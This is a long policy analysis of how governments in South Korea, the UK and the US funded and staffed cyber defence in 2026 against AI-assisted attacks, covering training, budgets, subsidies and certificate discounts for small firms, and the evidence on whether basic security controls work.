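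The White House did not explain how the new hires fitted with its request to abolish 867 posts. The two may be compatible, because many of those posts could be empty after so many departures. But applicants have reason to hesitate before joining an agency that is asking Congress for fewer jobs. Representative James Walkinshaw also warned that it would be hard to win people back after officials had publicly criticised the agency. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that in August Walkinshaw and other Democrats asked the GAO, Congress's audit office, to investigate the effects of the departures. They wrote that little was known about how CISA had replaced the lost knowledge.

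CISA's place in the effort also remained uncertain. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the force. Coordinating with infrastructure operators had been one of CISA's main jobs. In November the White House put its own cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. CISA still supports the Gold Eagle clearing house and will probably keep most of the work of telling organisations such as small-town water companies what to patch.

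The November announcement also included a rule requiring federal agencies to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days, a much stricter limit than the one in Cyber Essentials. Each agency will need enough technicians to meet the three-day deadline.

### How long it takes to train a specialist

South Korea published a plan for its security industry on 16 April, two days after the ministry's notice to security chiefs. In the plan, the government promised to revise training for ethical hackers, who look for flaws with the owner's permission, and to designate more regional graduate schools in security, according to Cho Jung-heon in Seoul Shinmun.

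The Korea Information Technology Research Institute (KITRI), which had run one of the South Korean state's main hacker courses, went bankrupt and dissolved in August 2026 with debts of about 8.5 billion won. It taught the course, Best of the Best, from 2012 to 2025 and spent 66.7 billion won of public money on it. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in iNews24 that officials never evaluated KITRI's suitability or finances in those 14 years. The course may still have trained its students well, but without those evaluations officials had little basis for revising what KITRI did.

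Industry training is modest. ZDNet Korea reported that the Korea Information Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, planned income of 6.06 billion won for 19 training projects in 2026. That is about 0.17% of what MSIT plans to spend on new processors in 2027.

A master's degree in South Korea usually takes two years, so a student who starts in March 2027 will finish in early 2029. At the growth rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow more than 30-fold in those two years. The trend may well slow, but teachers cannot assume that today's methods will still be useful when students graduate. They would do better to focus on knowledge that lasts, such as how networks and operating systems work.

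The NCSC's new AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence in Manchester will train cyber and AI experts for the British government. The Treasury gave no budget, student numbers or opening date for it. The government has also launched a Cyber Profession, a scheme for recruiting and training security staff across public services. Both should help departments that lose specialists to better-paid private jobs. Neither came with a published estimate of the public sector's staff shortage, so it is impossible to tell whether they are large enough.

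In the US, CISA funds scholarships of up to $27,000 for a first degree and $37,000 for a graduate degree, according to ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent* (2026). CISA's parent department also offers students part-time apprenticeships, which let them do some useful work while learning and can lead to permanent jobs. Neither route will quickly replace a senior official who has left and who had contacts at every large electricity company.

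Hiring experienced people is faster than training new ones, although Mullin still expected it to take a year. It also doesn't increase the number of specialists in the country. If KISA fills its 58 vacancies with analysts from security companies, those companies will have fewer analysts to serve small firms. Banks such as Hana also want to recruit specialists, and their 2027 plans will push salaries up. Only training increases the supply, so it is worth funding now even though it cannot help in 2027.

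### Whether AI tools can fill the gap

Governments hope that software will do much of the work they cannot find people to do. KISA planned to use generative AI at every stage of its response to break-ins, and both the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield depend on AI tools. AI is a cheap way to search for flaws, as the $168 runs in AISI's December tests showed. According to Stan, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the BBC in October that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector.

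If a technician needs half a day on average to confirm each of those 500 flaws, test a fix and install it, the work takes 250 working days, which is more than one person's year. A department with no spare technicians will have a longer list of known problems than before, as the maintainers of open-source software did after Project Glasswing.

The UK's vulnerability monitoring service for public bodies provides the best evidence that a central tool can speed up repairs. DSIT's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* describes how the service scans for weaknesses in the domain name system, which turns a website's name into the number computers use to find it. An attacker who exploits such a weakness can send visitors to a false copy of a government site. The average time to fix serious weaknesses fell from nearly two months to eight days, and the backlog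 fell by three quarters.

The department published these results about its own service, and they apply to one kind of weakness. Correcting a domain record usually means changing a setting, which is much easier than updating a hospital's patient database. Besides scanning, the service sent each warning to the person responsible, with clear instructions, and followed the case until somebody had solved the problem. KISA's alerts to security chiefs would probably work better with the same follow-up. Ian Murray, the minister who announced the figures, said that "technology alone isn't enough" and launched the Cyber Profession on the same occasion.

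AI could reduce staffing needs most in monitoring. Keeping one person at a screen for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness. Few small companies can afford that, and even South Korean financial firms often lacked round-the-clock monitoring. A program that checks the records overnight and wakes one employee when something looks wrong needs far fewer people. The attackers' current tools leave enough traces that such a program has a good chance of detecting them.

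The program can also block a suspicious login by itself, and a mistake there does little harm. But restarting a payment system causes an outage that somebody has to answer for. During the PHP emergency, KB Kookmin Bank secured two of its five affected services and decided to suspend the other three while it worked on them. An official at a commercial bank told The Korea Times that the flaw and the earlier attacks together had put security teams under intense pressure. Although AI tools had helped find the PHP flaws, people still had to deal with the consequences.

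AI can therefore fill only part of the staffing gap. It can take over much of the searching, sorting and overnight monitoring, but it increases the demand for people who can judge a finding and repair a system without breaking it, the kind of experienced staff CISA lost.

### Yearly budgets and supplementary money

A yearly budget sets spending well in advance. South Korea's proposal of 1 September has to cover spending until the end of December 2027, 16 months later. At AISI's February rate, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about ten times as long by then, but the proposal looked out of date much sooner. The breach at Shinhan Bank became known 29 days after the cabinet approved the proposal, and the PHP flaws became public three weeks after that.

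Much of what governments need to buy is still predictable. Staff at the South Korean data centre knew which 963 pieces of equipment were too old, and replacing them was justified regardless of any new AI model. Many of the autumn's break-ins also exploited neglect of basic security. A normal yearly budget can pay for that kind of maintenance, provided that ministers do not treat it as the easiest thing to postpone.

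A government can meet sudden needs during the year with a supplementary budget, which parliament passes after the main one. South Korea used a 2025 supplementary budget to pay for its free checks of smaller firms. ZDNet Korea reported that the checks found about 90,000 weaknesses, or around 40 at each firm. Each check cost less than 1.5 million won on average. This was good value if the firms fixed the weaknesses, but MSIT did not publish how many did.

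Supplementary budgets are still slow, because they need a proposal, a vote and then contracts with the companies that do the work. MSIT reported the results of those checks only in March 2026. Governments can also spend the money on something else. South Korea had another supplementary budget in 2026, which brought MSIT's total for the year to 23.8 trillion won, but the budget for hacking response was still slightly below its 2025 level in the ministry's September figures.

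A reserve is quicker because the finance ministry can release the money without waiting for a new budget law. The government sets the sum aside in the main budget without assigning it to any programme. British departments can claim money from the Treasury's reserve and must account for it to MPs. A spending document published by the UK Parliament has a section for such claims, and lists £40.5 million that one department received for an AI programme after the spending review had fixed its budget.

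Reserve money suits short-term emergency work, such as paying security companies to check thousands of servers in the week after a flaw becomes public. The agency needs to agree prices and contracts beforehand, or it will spend much of that week on paperwork. Reserve money is a poor way to employ people, because a qualified analyst will seldom leave a secure job for a post with six months of funding. KISA's centre needs its permanent analysts funded from the main budget, and a reserve for emergencies like the PHP one.

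## November 2026: subsidies and advisers for small firms

On 3 November 2026 the UK announced £9.4 million to help small firms with Cyber Essentials certificates and advisers. On 26 November the South Korean outlet iNews24 reported that the country's science ministry (MSIT) wanted 50 billion won, about $34 million, to give 10,000 small companies an AI-based security service. The British discount on certificates and the Korean service would each reach roughly one business in a thousand.

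### What South Korea offered small firms before November

Ryu Je-myeong, the second vice science minister, promised consulting for small firms on 28 April, and the government's plan of 29 May added a web tool and software checks. ZDNet Korea had reported in March, before the Mythos announcement, that the ministry had already paid for the tool from the 2025 supplementary budget and would release it by the end of June. The tool helps a firm list its equipment and assess its security, then ranks the improvements the firm can afford and identifies government programmes that would share the cost. This suits owners who do not know what to buy, but they still have to find the tool and act on the results.

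For the software checks, the ministry planned to let small software companies use its advanced AI models to search their products for flaws, according to Asia Business Daily. If a developer fixes a flaw in an accounting program that thousands of shops use, they can all benefit.

KISA does most of the hands-on work through its regional support centres. It opened five more in 2026, bringing the total to 15. Park Jinwan, who runs KISA's regional work, presented the year's results at a briefing (Bang Eun-ju, ZDNet Korea, 2026). KISA provided consulting and security packages to 104 firms and subsidised cloud security services for 394. Its travelling courses drew 700 people from 560 companies.

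KISA also offered free scans to companies in industries that matter to their regions. A scan lists the websites, servers and email systems that outsiders can see and checks them for weaknesses. By the end of October, 444 organisations had applied, 310 of them SMEs. The year before, the supplementary budget had paid for scans of 2,242 firms. The programmes had different rules, but the later one was much smaller even though the threat had grown.

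The centre in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, for example, had 66 places: 10 for consulting, 10 for packages of security products and 46 for cloud services, Park No-hoon (2026) reported in Newspim in August. Consultants look for weaknesses in a firm's servers, network and handling of personal data. The firm can then get a subsidy for a suitable product or service, and the centre later checks whether it has made the recommended changes. Few of the year's other measures for small firms included such a check.

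With the 80% subsidy for cloud services, a firm pays 900,000 won for a service that costs 4.5 million won, plus 450,000 won in VAT. On 21 October, eleven weeks after applications had opened, Park reported that the centre was still looking for firms to take this subsidy. Firms may have been slow to apply despite the discount and the news of the Shinhan breach three weeks earlier. The centre may also have had money left over because some firms chose cheaper services. Either way, MSIT should not assume that 10,000 firms will apply unprompted.

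Gyeonggi has also used students to partly address the shortage of specialists. Seoul Shinmun reported in October that 29 university students were joining experts on consulting visits to firms that had taken a free scan. Students can explain a report or turn on multi-factor login, but letting them restart a firm's payment server unsupervised would be risky.

Firms that hackers have already broken into need a different kind of help, because the intruder may still be in their systems. In August Bang described a KISA project in which the company Naru Security searches such firms' network data for threats and checks their systems for weaknesses. In KISA's figures for 2025, the most common response to an incident was to do nothing in particular (41.4%), and only 11.2% turned to outside experts.

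### The 50 billion won scheme

The new Korean scheme would be much bigger than small projects like these, which it would replace. Choi and Seo obtained an MSIT document describing how it would work. KISA would run the scheme. An assessor would first list a firm's computers and software and look for weaknesses in how the firm manages them. Consultants would then match the firm with a service from a private security company, and the state would pay part of the subscription. The service runs in the cloud and uses AI to analyse threats, choose a response and carry it out.

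Firms would receive no cash or staff. A ministry official told Choi and Seo that the aim was to stop small firms from buying a product once and then having to run it themselves. This is sensible, because owners trust a firewall that may offer little protection if nobody has checked it since installation. The scheme also funds tests of the services' technical quality and security before small firms rely on them.

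The first sentence of Choi and Seo's article gives a figure of 20,000 firms, but the headline and the ministry's document both give 10,000. The lower number is almost certainly right. It works out at 5 million won per firm, enough for a cloud subsidy at the current limit of 3.6 million won plus 1.4 million for the assessment and consulting. With 20,000 firms, the average would be 2.5 million won, which is less than the full cloud subsidy alone.

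Five million won is more than the yearly security budget of 70.4% of these firms, according to Bang. The subsidy could therefore more than double what a typical participant spends on protection, but the firm may cancel the service when the subsidy ends. The state already lets firms use its older cloud service for up to three years, and MSIT would do well to give participants in the new scheme a similar period, with a subsidy that falls each year.

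Expanding so quickly will be difficult. Ten thousand firms is about 25 times the number that received a cloud subsidy in 2026 and eight times the 1,237 that used the older service in 2022. If the assessment and consulting take two working days per firm, the scheme will need about 90 full-time specialists for a year. Banks will be trying to hire the same people. KISA could save time by scanning each firm automatically first and sending experts only to those with serious problems, but an external scan would miss internal details such as who knows the administrator's password.

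### Whether the December budget paid for it

The scheme is going ahead, but its size is uncertain. Segye Ilbo reported on 15 October that the government's budget proposal included 50 billion won for small firms' security, up from 3 billion. Choi and Seo wrote six weeks later that the ministry was still trying to secure the money. Both reports could be right, because the National Assembly did not vote on the budget until 2 December. SBS's report of the ministry's brief outline of the final budget includes no figure for the scheme.

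The best evidence of funding came on 6 December, when Bang reported that KISA would support AI-based security services for small firms in 2027 and invite applications in February. KISA had briefed reporters "recently", possibly before the vote. A planned start date makes it likely that the scheme has some money but does not confirm the 50 billion won. If KISA received only 20 billion won, it could support 4,000 firms at the same spending per firm.

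Even the full sum would be modest compared with other support for small business. Segye Ilbo reported that South Korea's ministry for SMEs and start-ups had a 2027 budget of 18.3 trillion won. That includes 172.8 billion won for trials in small factories of physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. This is more than three times what the state planned to spend on defending small and mid-sized firms of every kind from AI attacks. The connected machines in those factories will also need protection.

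### On-site help in South Korea

On 12 November, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee announced a National Cyber Resilience Task Force, which will consider sending help to small firms and local community facilities. The help would range from finding weaknesses to advice on fixing them and recovering from an attack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches task force against AI-powered cyberattacks*. Lee Won-tae, a professor at Kookmin University, leads the group, which includes private experts, officials and the National Intelligence Service.

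The task force assumes that nobody can prevent every attack, so essential services must be able to continue or recover quickly. The committee mentioned refrigeration among the everyday systems now under threat. For a small food wholesaler, resilience might mean a thermometer with its own alarm, a way to control the freezer by hand and the phone number of someone who can come at night. None of this requires AI, and a visiting adviser could arrange much of it in one afternoon.

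The task force aims to finish a national strategy and a plan to carry it out by the end of March 2027, four months after the Assembly passed the 2027 budget. Any large on-site service would therefore have to use money already in that budget, wait for a supplementary budget or start in 2028. SBS reported that when reporters asked science minister Bae Kyung-hoon on 2 December about a proposed survey of all the country's IT equipment, he said, as he had in October, that a government announcement was coming soon.

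The government could reach some owners sooner through a programme it has already funded. The SME ministry's 2027 budget includes 13.5 billion won to send counsellors to self-employed people who have trouble using government services. These counsellors are not security experts, but they could help an owner apply to KISA for a scan.

### The British discount on Cyber Essentials

The UK took a simpler approach and cut the price of its existing certificate, Cyber Essentials. In *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced a 75% discount for SMEs, which now pay between £80 and £125 plus VAT for the standard certificate, depending on their size. According to techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026), the £2.4 million fund for the discount will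 close at the end of March 2027, or earlier if the money runs out.

If £80 to £125 is a quarter of the price, the full price is £320 to £500 and the subsidy is £240 to £375. The fund could therefore pay for 10,000 certificates if only the smallest firms applied, or 6,400 if every applicant paid the highest price. The official estimate is slightly lower, at around 6,000, according to LBC's *‘Vulnerable’ SMEs to get discount on Government-backed cyber security scheme*. At that number, the fund would spend about £400 per firm, more than the largest subsidy, so some of the money probably pays for running the scheme.

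Six thousand firms are about 0.4% of the UK's 1.4 million private businesses with employees, or 0.1% of all 5.5 million private businesses. But assessors issued only about 42,200 standard Cyber Essentials certificates in 2025, or roughly 17,600 every five months, so 6,000 more during the five-month discount would be an increase of about a third.

Some of the 6,000 subsidised certificates will go to firms that would have paid the full price. The government limits this waste by excluding firms that have held a certificate in the last four years. If half of the subsidised firms would have paid anyway, the £2.4 million buys only 3,000 additional certificates, at £800 each.

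The discount is first come, first served, which is cheap to administer but favours firms that follow government announcements. Most businesses with fewer than ten employees had not heard of Cyber Essentials in late 2025, so they are unlikely to be among the first to apply. The government could have reserved part of the fund for the smallest firms, or for industries that hold sensitive data, such as dental practices and solicitors.

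The discount is worth at most £375, so the savings of thousands of pounds in the announcement's title would have to come from avoided attacks. The department puts the average cost of a significant attack at £195,000. If that is right, the full £320 fee would be worthwhile for a firm whose yearly chance of such an attack fell by one in 600. Owners who believe the figure hardly need a discount, but the price cut may still help by giving owners a deadline and a reason to act before April.

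The discount covers little of the larger cost of new equipment. For the small health company that could not afford £18,000 for new computers, it would save about 2% of that sum. An earlier programme sent free advisers to small firms, but Virtual Engineering Centre's *Funded Cyber Essentials Programme* told applicants that they would have to buy any extra software or hardware themselves. The Scottish Government has funded a more generous offer through the technology trade body ScotlandIS. ScotlandIS's *Cyber Essentials Funding* describes grants of up to £1,000 towards certification, twice the highest standard fee.

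The discount also covers only the first year, and the fund will have closed by the time the certificate expires. A micro-business that paid £80 will then have to pay £320 to renew. The Isle of Man's Cyber Security Centre says some assessors give returning customers a discount, but a busy owner may well still let the certificate lapse when the price quadruples.

### Free certificates for suppliers

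The other £7 million of the British package is for suppliers of organisations that have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge. By November the Pledge had more than 230 signatories, up from about 60 in July. Each signatory can refer groups of small suppliers, which then get a free certificate. The department promised a free adviser only to selected suppliers with little expertise. The grant runs until the end of March 2029, so it amounts to about £2.9 million a year.

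Neither the department nor techUK gives a target for the number of firms. Certificates cost £320 to £500 each, so £7 million would pay for 14,000 to 21,900 of them if none of the money went to advisers. Advice costs much more: Fleximize's *cyber grants for smes* describes a 2025 British scheme that offered expert security reviews to 500 small firms, with public money covering £2,500 of each review and the firm paying £500. If an adviser and a certificate together cost £3,000 per supplier, the grant would cover about 2,300 suppliers, or ten for each signatory.

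That is still probably a better use of money than the discount. The adviser helps the firm make the changes, a step where many small firms get stuck, and the customer's request gives the owner a commercial reason to finish. Signatories also know which suppliers' failure could stop their business, so a supermarket can nominate the company that runs its delivery software instead of hoping it notices an advertisement.

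But the grant also spends public money on something that large companies could afford themselves. Split evenly among the signatories, the £7 million would come to about £30,000 each, which is trivial for a company like Marks & Spencer. The case for public money is that a small supplier often has many customers, and each would prefer another customer to pay. The government could have asked signatories to match the grant, which would have doubled the funding at little cost to any of them.

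The £9.4 million package is small compared with the government's other plans. The October Budget measures listed in the department's announcement total £194 million, including the National Agentic Security Unit, so the package is equal to only about 5% of them. SC Media UK's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* discussed a £90 million funding injection alongside the Pledge in July. It is unclear whether the £9.4 million is part of that sum or new money.

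### Training and discounts from large companies

Private companies are also adding support. ITPro's *BT teams up with tech industry big hitters* reports that the British telecoms company BT will provide more than 100,000 hours of training between early 2027 and the end of 2028. Its partners include CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Fortinet and Anthropic. Owners will go through a simulated attack, deciding what to do as the damage spreads to customers and finances, and then write a plan for their own business.

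If each participant takes four hours of training, the programme will reach about 25,000 people, equal to less than 2% of the number of British businesses with employees. That is still several times as many as the discount will reach. The exercises should be useful, because an owner who has practised calling the bank and disconnecting a server will do it faster during a real attack. BT and several of its partners sell security products, so some of the advice will probably promote them.

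In early December the British government announced more offers, this time to get small firms to use more technology. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* lists training and price cuts from 17 companies, including an AI receptionist at half price for six months. The department also recommends the NCSC's free Cyber Action Toolkit, which gives small businesses a personalised list of steps. Small firms can gain from better software, but each new program that holds customer data adds another login to protect. The government would have done better to make basic steps such as multi-factor login a condition of the discounts.

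### Price and reach compared

South Korea's plan resembles Japan's approved monitoring service, which predates Mythos. A Japanese firm pays about 144,000 yen a year to have its network and devices monitored. That is less than half of the 5 million won South Korea would spend on each firm, though the Korean sum also covers an assessment and consulting.

| Scheme | What the firm gets | Public money per firm | What the firm pays | Reach |
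|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, existing cloud subsidy | Subscription to a cloud security service | Up to 3.6 million won | 20% of the price plus VAT | 394 firms in 2026 |
| South Korea, AI service from 2027 | Assessment, consulting and subscription | About 5 million won | Not announced | 10,000 firms planned |
| UK, certificate discount | Standard Cyber Essentials | £240 to £375 | £80 to £125 plus VAT | About 6,000 firms |
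| UK, grant for Pledge suppliers | Certificate, with an adviser for some | At least £320 | Nothing for the certificate | No target published |
| Japan, approved helpers | Monitoring, helpdesk, emergency help, insurance | Part of the fees | About 12,000 yen a month before subsidy | Several thousand firms |

South Korea's plan would reach 10,000 firms, about 0.12% of its 8.04 million SMEs and almost the same share as the British discount will reach. Both countries' totals include many self-employed people with little more than a phone to protect, so the share reached among firms that need help is higher. The Korean plan costs much more per firm helped because it pays for work throughout the year. It comes to about $4 for every small business in the country. The British package comes to about $2 for each private business, and the government will spend part of that as late as 2029.

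Neither government could buy this kind of service for every small firm. Spending five million won on each of South Korea's 8.04 million SMEs would cost 40 trillion won, more than MSIT's entire budget. A subsidy makes sense for firms whose failure would hurt many others, and as a way to help the market grow until prices fall. Most other firms will depend on safer products and on whoever already looks after their IT.

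### What each kind of help does the day after a new flaw appears

These offers differ most in value when something changes. Suppose a small firm runs its own website on PHP and, as in October, a serious flaw becomes public on a Tuesday night, with a fix the next day.

| Help the firm bought earlier | What happens on Thursday morning |
|---|---|
| One-off scan or consultation | Nothing new, though a good list of equipment shows whether the firm uses PHP |
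| Cyber Essentials certificate | The firm must install the fix, but has 14 days to do so |
| Monitoring service | The supplier may block or detect an attack, but the firm must still install the fix |
| Managed service that includes updates | The supplier can install the fix without waiting for the owner |

A consultant can find a forgotten server, remove a former employee's account and show the owner how to restore a backup, all of which will still help months later. The autumn's attackers mostly looked for such ordinary weaknesses, so a single visit could help a neglected business far more than a year of unread alerts. A consultation in June cannot, however, warn a firm about a flaw discovered in August.

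A certified firm has promised to install urgent updates within two weeks. It may also have turned on automatic updates, which will close many flaws overnight without anyone's help. But the assessor does not come back when an urgent update is released, and if the person who filled in the questionnaire has left, the firm may not notice that the two weeks have begun.

A continuous service is better suited to a threat that changes every month, provided that it includes fixing flaws as well as monitoring. Monitoring shortens the time an intruder can spend inside a firm's systems, which matters when even large banks take days to notice one, but it does not remove the flaw that let the intruder in. MSIT says it will settle the list of services for its new scheme in early 2027. It should require suppliers either to install urgent updates themselves or to phone somebody who can. Otherwise, the service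 will record break-ins at many firms that an update could have prevented.

The firm and its supplier also need to agree, before an emergency, what the supplier can do without asking. A small manufacturer might let the supplier update its website at any time but ask for a call before the supplier touches the machine that controls production. Agreeing this takes perhaps an hour during the consulting stage. Without an agreement, the supplier will have to wait for an owner who may be asleep or on holiday.

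KISA's service that helps home users remove outdated programs through their antivirus software closed for the year on 4 November, two weeks after the PHP emergency began, according to OhmyNews. KISA plans to resume it in 2027 and add more antivirus makers from 2028. Attacks continue through the winter, and a similar gap would be much more dangerous in a service that protects a firm's servers. KISA should make sure that subscriptions under the new scheme do not all expire in December, before the next budget is available.

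### The risk of relying on a few suppliers

A shared service puts many firms at risk together. If five suppliers divided the 10,000 Korean firms equally, each would have some control over the systems of 2,000 firms, and a criminal who broke into one supplier could use that access against all of its customers. A supplier's mistake can also harm all of its customers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

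Having more suppliers would reduce this risk less if they all rent the same AI model, because an outage or a new American export control could weaken every service on the same day. KISA can ask each applicant which model it uses and what its service would do without that model. When the AI is unavailable, a basic set of fixed rules that blocks known attacks would be enough for most small firms.

A company that won its customers through a subsidy could also raise its price when the subsidy ends, because changing supplier is a nuisance once a firm has handed over its records, settings and passwords. The state can limit this risk by making suppliers publish the price they will charge after the subsidy and hand over a firm's data in a usable form when it leaves. The state can demand such terms much more easily before February, while suppliers still want a place in the scheme.

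These dangers do not outweigh the case for shared services. A ten-person firm already depends on the company that hosts its website, the maker of its accounting software and often one local IT technician. A competent supplier that watches 2,000 networks will notice a new attack on the first one hit and can protect the other 1,999. A regulator can also inspect five suppliers far more easily than 10,000 small firms. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would take this approach by putting security duties on medium and large IT providers. The ministry could write similar duties into its contracts under the Korean scheme, including telling customers promptly about a breach and limiting how many machines receive an untested update at once.

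## How much the measures reduce the risk: the evidence so far

Most of the official advice in 2026 relied on the claim that basic controls, such as installing software updates promptly and using multi-factor login, stop most attacks, including those that use AI. The claim fits the incidents that the UK's NCSC handled up to August. It is less certain for attacks by the newest AI models, which took over a well-protected test network in December, though nobody was actively defending it. No government has yet shown how many attacks its 2026 measures prevented.

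### Basic controls, state defence or safer software

Officials who put basic controls first argue that AI mainly makes old methods faster and cheaper. If an attacker's program tries leaked passwords at 10,000 companies instead of 100, a second login step can still block it at every company that has one. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division said in September that the measures that would have stopped past attacks would also stop those of the next 18 months (Geller, 2026, *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). In November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents could come within months, but he blamed old weaknesses that attackers could now find more easily (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). On this view, the growing threat is a reason to fix those weaknesses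 sooner, before spending on anything more elaborate.

Some critics in South Korea think companies cannot defend themselves alone. Lim Jong-in, the former presidential adviser, therefore called in The Korea Times for a shared state platform. The lawmaker Lee Ju-hee argued at a hearing on 6 October that companies' own checks were not enough to stop attacks at the level of a frontier model. iNews24 reported that Lee wants the government to test more organisations continuously with powerful AI, chosen by how much harm a break-in would do, regardless of their size. The argument for state help is most convincing where the state has something a company lacks. A bank sees only the attacks on its own systems, while an agency that sees the same attacker at several banks can warn others. The government may also have access to restricted models that a hospital cannot get.

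Others would put most of the responsibility on software makers. If AI finds flaws faster than users can install patches, even disciplined users will fall behind. Makers can design products that rule out whole classes of flaw. Both of October's PHP flaws, for example, were mistakes in handling memory, and some programming languages prevent most such mistakes automatically. Passkeys similarly protect against password theft. The user's device holds a secret that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot steal it.

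The NCSC agrees with this as a long-term aim. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that finding and manually patching every flaw cannot keep pace with AI, and that automated repairs will not fix insecure foundations. The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches, which could give software makers a financial reason to change. Any such change would take years to have its full effect because old software stays in use for so long, whereas a firm can turn on multi-factor login this week.

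The three approaches are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mainly about what to pay for first. The one clear factual disagreement is about how easy AI attacks are to detect. Lim says AI agents leave almost no traces, but the NCSC found the autumn's attack tools noisy, and investigators of the South Korean bank breaches found traces of an AI agent on a server. The evidence so far favours the NCSC, though later tools may be quieter.

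### What the NCSC saw in a year of incidents

The NCSC's annual review of 3 November is the best evidence of how attackers have been getting into British organisations. The review covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, so it includes less than five months after the Mythos announcement and none of the autumn attacks.

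At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited an internet-facing application, sent staff a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote access service. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*, the NCSC's incident team saw attackers using AI tools, but none of those uses made a new class of attack possible. Even state-backed groups relied mostly on known flaws, often because the victim had not installed an available patch in time.

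This is good evidence for putting basic controls first, but it does not mean they would have prevented 88% of the incidents. An attacker who gets in through a website may be using a flaw that has no patch, and a well-written phishing message can fool someone at a certified firm.

The NCSC also sees an unusual selection of attacks. In June Horne said it had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). If the NCSC counts these the same way as the 337 cases it supported over the whole year, they were about 60% of the total. Its findings are therefore a better guide to attacks on hospitals and power companies than on small shops. It can also study only the attacks that somebody noticed, so an AI attacker good enough to stay hidden,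 which some critics fear most, would not appear in its data.

| Incidents | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NCSC | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Cases that needed its support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant cases | 204 | 80 |

The earlier figures come from Cybernews' *Empty shelves and stalled production lines* (2025). The fall of about 60% in the most serious cases is poor evidence that the 2026 measures worked, because ministers did not send their letter until more than seven months into the second year. The numbers also vary a lot. Nationally significant cases rose from 89 one year to a record 204 the next, and just three software flaws accounted for 29 of the 429 cases in the year to August 2025. The NCSC cautions that incidents do not follow a simple trend. Hinton asked the NCSC whether it had measured both years in the same way but had not received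 a reply when the article came out.

The NCSC thinks its Early Warning alerts, which told 8,500 organisations that intruders might already be in their systems, probably prevented some incidents. This is plausible, because an early alert can let a firm remove an intruder before any files are lost. To estimate the effect, the NCSC would need to find out how many recipients acted and what happened to those that did not.

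### Fewer insurance claims from certified firms

The British government's preferred evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK's SMEs are breached* (2026) instead reports 92% fewer claims. The difference matters because so few firms are certified that they would make far fewer claims in total than uncertified firms even if certification had no effect. The figure is useful only if it compares the share of insured firms in each group that made a claim.

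Even then, the official figure probably overstates the effect, because careful firms are more likely to get certified. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and certification changes neither. If only careful firms get certified, and nine in ten uncertified firms are careless, the uncertified firms will have an average chance of 9.1%. Certified firms will then claim 89% less often, which is almost the official figure.

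That example is deliberately extreme. Certification revealed weaknesses that some firms had not known about, and fixing them should have reduced those firms' risk, but the 92% figure does not measure by how much.

The way the scheme works may widen the gap further. Small firms get free insurance with the certificate and may forget they have it, making them less likely to claim than firms that pay for a policy. Nearly three-quarters of certificates in the year to June 2026 were renewals. A firm that closes after a serious attack does not renew, so over time the certified group loses some of the firms that were hit hardest.

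Insurers could produce better evidence by comparing suppliers that had to certify because a customer signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge with similar suppliers whose customers did not sign. Whether a supplier had a certificate would then depend less on how cautious it was.

A lower risk for certified firms may also mean a higher risk for others. If a criminal group can handle only 20 victims a month and one firm keeps it out, it may attack another instead. AI weakens this effect because automation lets the group try both firms at little extra cost, but the effect remains as long as people have to negotiate the ransoms.

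### What surveys and claims showed before Mythos

Surveys do not establish whether the measures reduce the risk either. In the government's breaches survey, carried out in late 2025, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, about the same share as the year before. In another government survey, of medium and large businesses, the share that said they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30%. The steady breach rate does not mean that the controls failed, because most of the 43% reported phishing, and even firms with excellent protection receive phishing messages. Firms that improve their monitoring may also notice more attacks.

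Ransomware is a better test because locked files usually mean several protections have failed. According to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*, the share of businesses reporting it fell from 3% to 1%. That would be a large improvement, but 1% of a sample of 2,112 is only about 20 businesses, and the survey ended before governments began their response to Mythos.

*Fewer claims, bigger bills* (Heaton, 2026) describes a report from Chubb, a large insurer, whose small business customers in the UK and Europe made claims more often in 2025 than in 2024. Their average claim rose from about $51,000 to $83,000. In the US, small firms' claims also became more frequent but cost less on average. Chubb's customers are not typical of all small firms, and higher legal costs can make a claim more expensive without any change in the attack. Still, the increases are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions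 from the fall in ransomware.

### A trial of help for small firms

None of the schemes for small firms announced in 2026 appears to include a controlled trial, in which chance decides which firms get help first. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a consultant made a firm safer or the firm was already improving when it applied. The number of weaknesses found in free checks shows how much help firms need, but not how much safer they became.

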